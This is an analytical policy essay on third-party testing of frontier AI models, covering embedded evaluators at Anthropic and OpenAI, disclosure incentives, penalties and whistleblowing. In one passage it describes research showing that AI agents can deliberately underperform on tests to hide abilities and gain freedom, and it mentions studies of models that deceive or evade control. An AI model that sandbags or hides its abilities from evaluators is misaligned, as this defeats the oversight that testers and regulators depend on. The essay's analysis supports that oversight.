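Auditors in Gujarat reported pollution much more honestly when the regulator assigned them to plants at random, paid them from a common pool and had their readings rechecked. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar separation between assessors and developers for covered frontier models. Federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would do the assessments. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. Agencies would keep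 the final decision on whether a model meets the standard. The NSA director now has authority over both the standard and that decision.

That would make the testers independent of developers but not of the government. The centres work under contract for the Defense Department, which buys OpenAI's models and has spent much of 2026 fighting Anthropic. A developer in Anthropic's position might reasonably want a tester that does not rely on the department.

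Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would hire their own assessors from a list of licensed organisations. This keeps some of the problem Gujarat had, because a lenient assessor may win more clients. The Commerce Department could revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved lacked adequate safeguards. That would be the main penalty assessors faced, since they would be largely immune from lawsuits. The department could also order a second assessment to check the first, which is probably the better protection because officials wouldn't have to wait for a disaster.

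Random re-testing is less useful in AI than in pollution control. Suppose a thorough second test catches a hider 60 percent of the time. If the authority re-tests one model in three, the chance of detection is only 20 percent. Testing every model raises that chance to 60 percent and cuts the fine needed to deter hiding in the $60 million example from $240 million to $40 million. Since so few frontier models are released each year, the authority can probably test all of them and keep only the questions and dates secret.

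Even a well-paid independent tester can miss deliberate deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out serious deception only at the fourth, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Many of the paper's authors have an interest in promoting this auditing because they work for organisations that would do it, so their frankness about its limits is fairly convincing.

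Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors. They propose modeling this body on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have begun letting outsiders work on their premises. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026)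 notes, but it can require them to remove sensitive information.

METR's first results under close access appeared three weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR can refuse fees more easily than most testers because it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

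The assessment concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside tester with inside access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR was less comfortable than Anthropic about Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

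Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It expressed less certainty in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator. That is below two, but readers of the public report would assume a wider margin. A developer can mislead people about a threshold without publishing a false number, and in this case only someone with the private version could tell.

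According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe the important gaps. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, but METR has a record of criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a staff survey.

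OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company with access limited to an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for problems such as deception.

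NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI seemed to be retreating from a pledge Altman made on 12 September. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a separate agreement with the White House, a claim Mowshowitz found plausible.

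Evaluators who work inside a company have a clear advantage over those who test only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They may also notice which tests the company dropped. But Apollo and Transluce are mainly studying whether OpenAI's models deceive or evade control. That helps when the model itself is hiding its abilities, but does less to check whether OpenAI has given a model the right cyber rating. The developers also chose these testers and their terms, and METR, which doesn't need Anthropic's money, still depends on Anthropic for continued access.

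### When silence counts as bad news

An authority can presume that a model is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise, as the EU does above its compute threshold. The FDA makes a similar presumption about drugs in its test for potential for abuse. Economists have a theory of when this works. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a buyer should be suspicious of a seller who could prove that a product is good but says nothing.

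Suppose each model has a danger score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and each developer can either prove its model's score or stay silent. The authority first assumes that the models of silent developers average 50. Every developer with a score below 50 then has a reason to prove it. The remaining scores run from 50 to 100, so the authority raises its guess to 75, and developers with scores below 75 prove theirs. This continues until only a developer with the highest score has nothing to gain by proving it.

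The argument fails if some developers have no results to disclose. Suppose half of all developers have never run the test, and the authority can't tell which. A developer with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test. In this example, developers withhold every score above about 59. The authority can remove this excuse by requiring all developers to run the test.

AI presents a harder problem, because a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a mathematical theory on the fact that an AI agent can hide abilities it has but cannot fake ones it lacks. A developer can therefore prove that its model is capable, and an authority can safely doubt a developer that claims this but refuses to prove it. The developer has no equivalent way to prove that its model is harmless.

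Bergemann and colleagues analyse a designer who tests an agent before deciding which actions to permit. When more capable agents are also closer to the designer's goals, testing works as well as if the designer already knew everything about the agent, because a capable agent wants to earn more freedom and a weak one cannot imitate it. When more capable agents are further from the designer's goals, they would deliberately underperform to get the treatment meant for weaker agents. Testing is then futile, and the designer can do no better than to give every agent the same permissions.

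The paper is about AI agents, but much the same reasoning applies to companies. If revealing a dangerous ability brings only restrictions, the developers whose models have the most dangerous abilities will be the least willing to reveal them. They need to gain something by taking the test, such as a faster decision or permission for a wider release once their safeguards pass.

A developer can also prove that it gave outside testers good tools, enough time and a version of the model without safeguards, because the testers can confirm it. An authority could therefore presume that a model is dangerous if its developer refuses this access, and otherwise judge the model on the test results. Testers would have to be free to disclose what they could not see. The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to describe any important limits on their access, and Apollo negotiated a similar right with OpenAI.

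### Penalties for exaggerating

Several American laws already apply to companies that overstate what their products can do. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. The same year DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law.

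A $400,000 fine would hardly matter to a leading AI developer. If the developer has an even chance of being caught, the fine deters exaggeration only if the label is worth $400,000 or less. Investors can sue for far more when a company's shares fall, but they have to show that the company misled them and generally that it did so knowingly or recklessly. A danger rating is partly an opinion, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion can mislead investors if the company does not hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. A developer might lose such a case if it called its model "Critical" after ignoring a failed test, but would probably win if it said it "cannot rule out" the danger.

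The FRONTIER Act's ban on false impressions applies equally to developers that overstate a danger, but it covers only their official reports. A developer could still exaggerate in interviews and launch posts. The bill would let states apply general consumer law to such claims, but would stop them from imposing their own safety disclosure and audit requirements on AI developers.

A simpler penalty would be for an authority to publish the ratings that outside testers had confirmed and announce when a model did not earn the rating its developer had advertised. This would deny exaggerators the prestige they wanted without requiring proof of intent. It could be unfair to a developer that chose a high rating out of caution, so the authority would have to distinguish developers that say a model is dangerous from those that treat it as dangerous while they find out.

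### Reports from employees and rivals

A company that hides a result has to trust everyone who knows about it. Suppose each of those people independently has a 2 percent chance of telling the authority. The chance that at least one of them tells is about 33 percent with 20 people and about 87 percent with 100.

The law can make employees more willing to speak up. California protects some safety staff from retaliation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties when they exceed $1 million. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could report serious incidents confidentially, but officials would not have to review those reports the way they would have to review a developer's.

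Employees are better at exposing a lie than a lack of effort. If a manager ends a test after a day because of the budget, the staff may not think anything improper has happened, and only a few may know what a longer test would have found.

Rivals and customers can also refer a model, as Amazon did with Fable 5. They have their own interests, so an authority should repeat a reported test before acting on it. The authority also needs a predictable way to respond. After Amazon's report, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down two models, which would not encourage another developer to disclose a flaw.

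The FRONTIER Act would allow the commerce secretary to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A temporary order would last at most 45 days and would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to produce adequate evidence. Officials could not use another law to restrict a model on the same grounds. Courts generally could not review a temporary order, so a model might be offline for weeks before a judge heard the developer's case.

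### Two combinations

The designs work differently together than alone. For example, suppose a developer that hides its model's danger would lose $60 million if the model were designated dangerous, one that exaggerates the danger would gain $60 million from designation, and the fine for either kind of dishonesty is $100 million.

The first combination pairs the fine with a $28 million concession for self-referral, with no outside test of developers that refer themselves. If a hider has a 20 percent chance of being caught, it expects to lose $32 million whether it hides or comes forward, so a slightly larger concession would make coming forward the better choice. But the concession also raises the exaggerator's prize to $88 million. If the exaggerator has only a 5 percent chance of being caught, it expects to gain almost $79 million, so this scheme would fill the authority's list with models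 that do not belong there.

The second combination removes the concession. Assigned testers examine every model with sealed tests, most rewards depend on safeguards, and a developer that restricts access gets the label automatically. Suppose the testers catch half of the developers that hide danger and 80 percent of those that exaggerate it. Hiding danger then costs $80 million on average, so the first developer refers its model. The second developer gains only $10 million from the label itself and expects to lose about $78 million by exaggerating.

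This depends heavily on how good the testers are. If they catch fewer than 37.5 percent of hiders, the $60 million developer will hide again. Restoring the $28 million concession would keep that developer honest even if the testers caught only 20 percent. The prize for exaggerating would rise to $38 million, but the exaggerator would still expect to lose about $72 million because someone would test its claim. A concession for self-referral is therefore much safer when the authority checks the developers that receive it.

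Testers can quickly check a developer's claim that its model is dangerous, because a working attack on a sealed target mostly settles the question. They should spend most of their time on models that developers say are safe. They will often miss a model barely over the threshold, but hiding such a model does less harm than hiding one far above it.

### Cost, capture and secrecy

METR's study of one question at one company took about half a year of one person's work. Testing every frontier model for several dangers would take far more, and developers want to hire the people who can do it. An authority could limit the work by giving every model a short screening test and reserving long tests for models that might plausibly be near a threshold. It could charge developers for these tests, but equal fees would burden small companies most. A fee based on revenue, paid into a common pool, would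 avoid this and keep the testers from depending on any one client.

Testers may become too close to the companies they examine, because testers and developers' staff belong to the same small profession and often change jobs. One contributor to Ziosi and colleagues' guide to California's law has since moved to Anthropic, and another to OpenAI. That does not suggest that either was biased. Waiting periods and rotating assignments would be less drastic than a ban on such moves, which would keep experienced people out of testing. Large developers could also shape the rules in their own favor by supporting tests that they already pass and that smaller rivals cannot afford.

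Secrecy makes both problems harder to see. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact trade secrets from the public version of an assessment, and those would probably include much of what Anthropic removed from METR's report. But officials could read the full version and review redactions that seemed too broad. This would help the authority more than the public, which would still have to trust someone who had seen the evidence.

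De Mooy points out that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. An AI authority could do the same by publishing which kinds of ability trigger a review, the deadline for a decision and how to appeal. De Mooy would also let the developer release its model if the deadline passed without a decision. That would protect developers from endless delay, but it would give a developer with a dangerous model a reason to cooperate slowly. The review period should therefore start only when the testers have everything they asked for.
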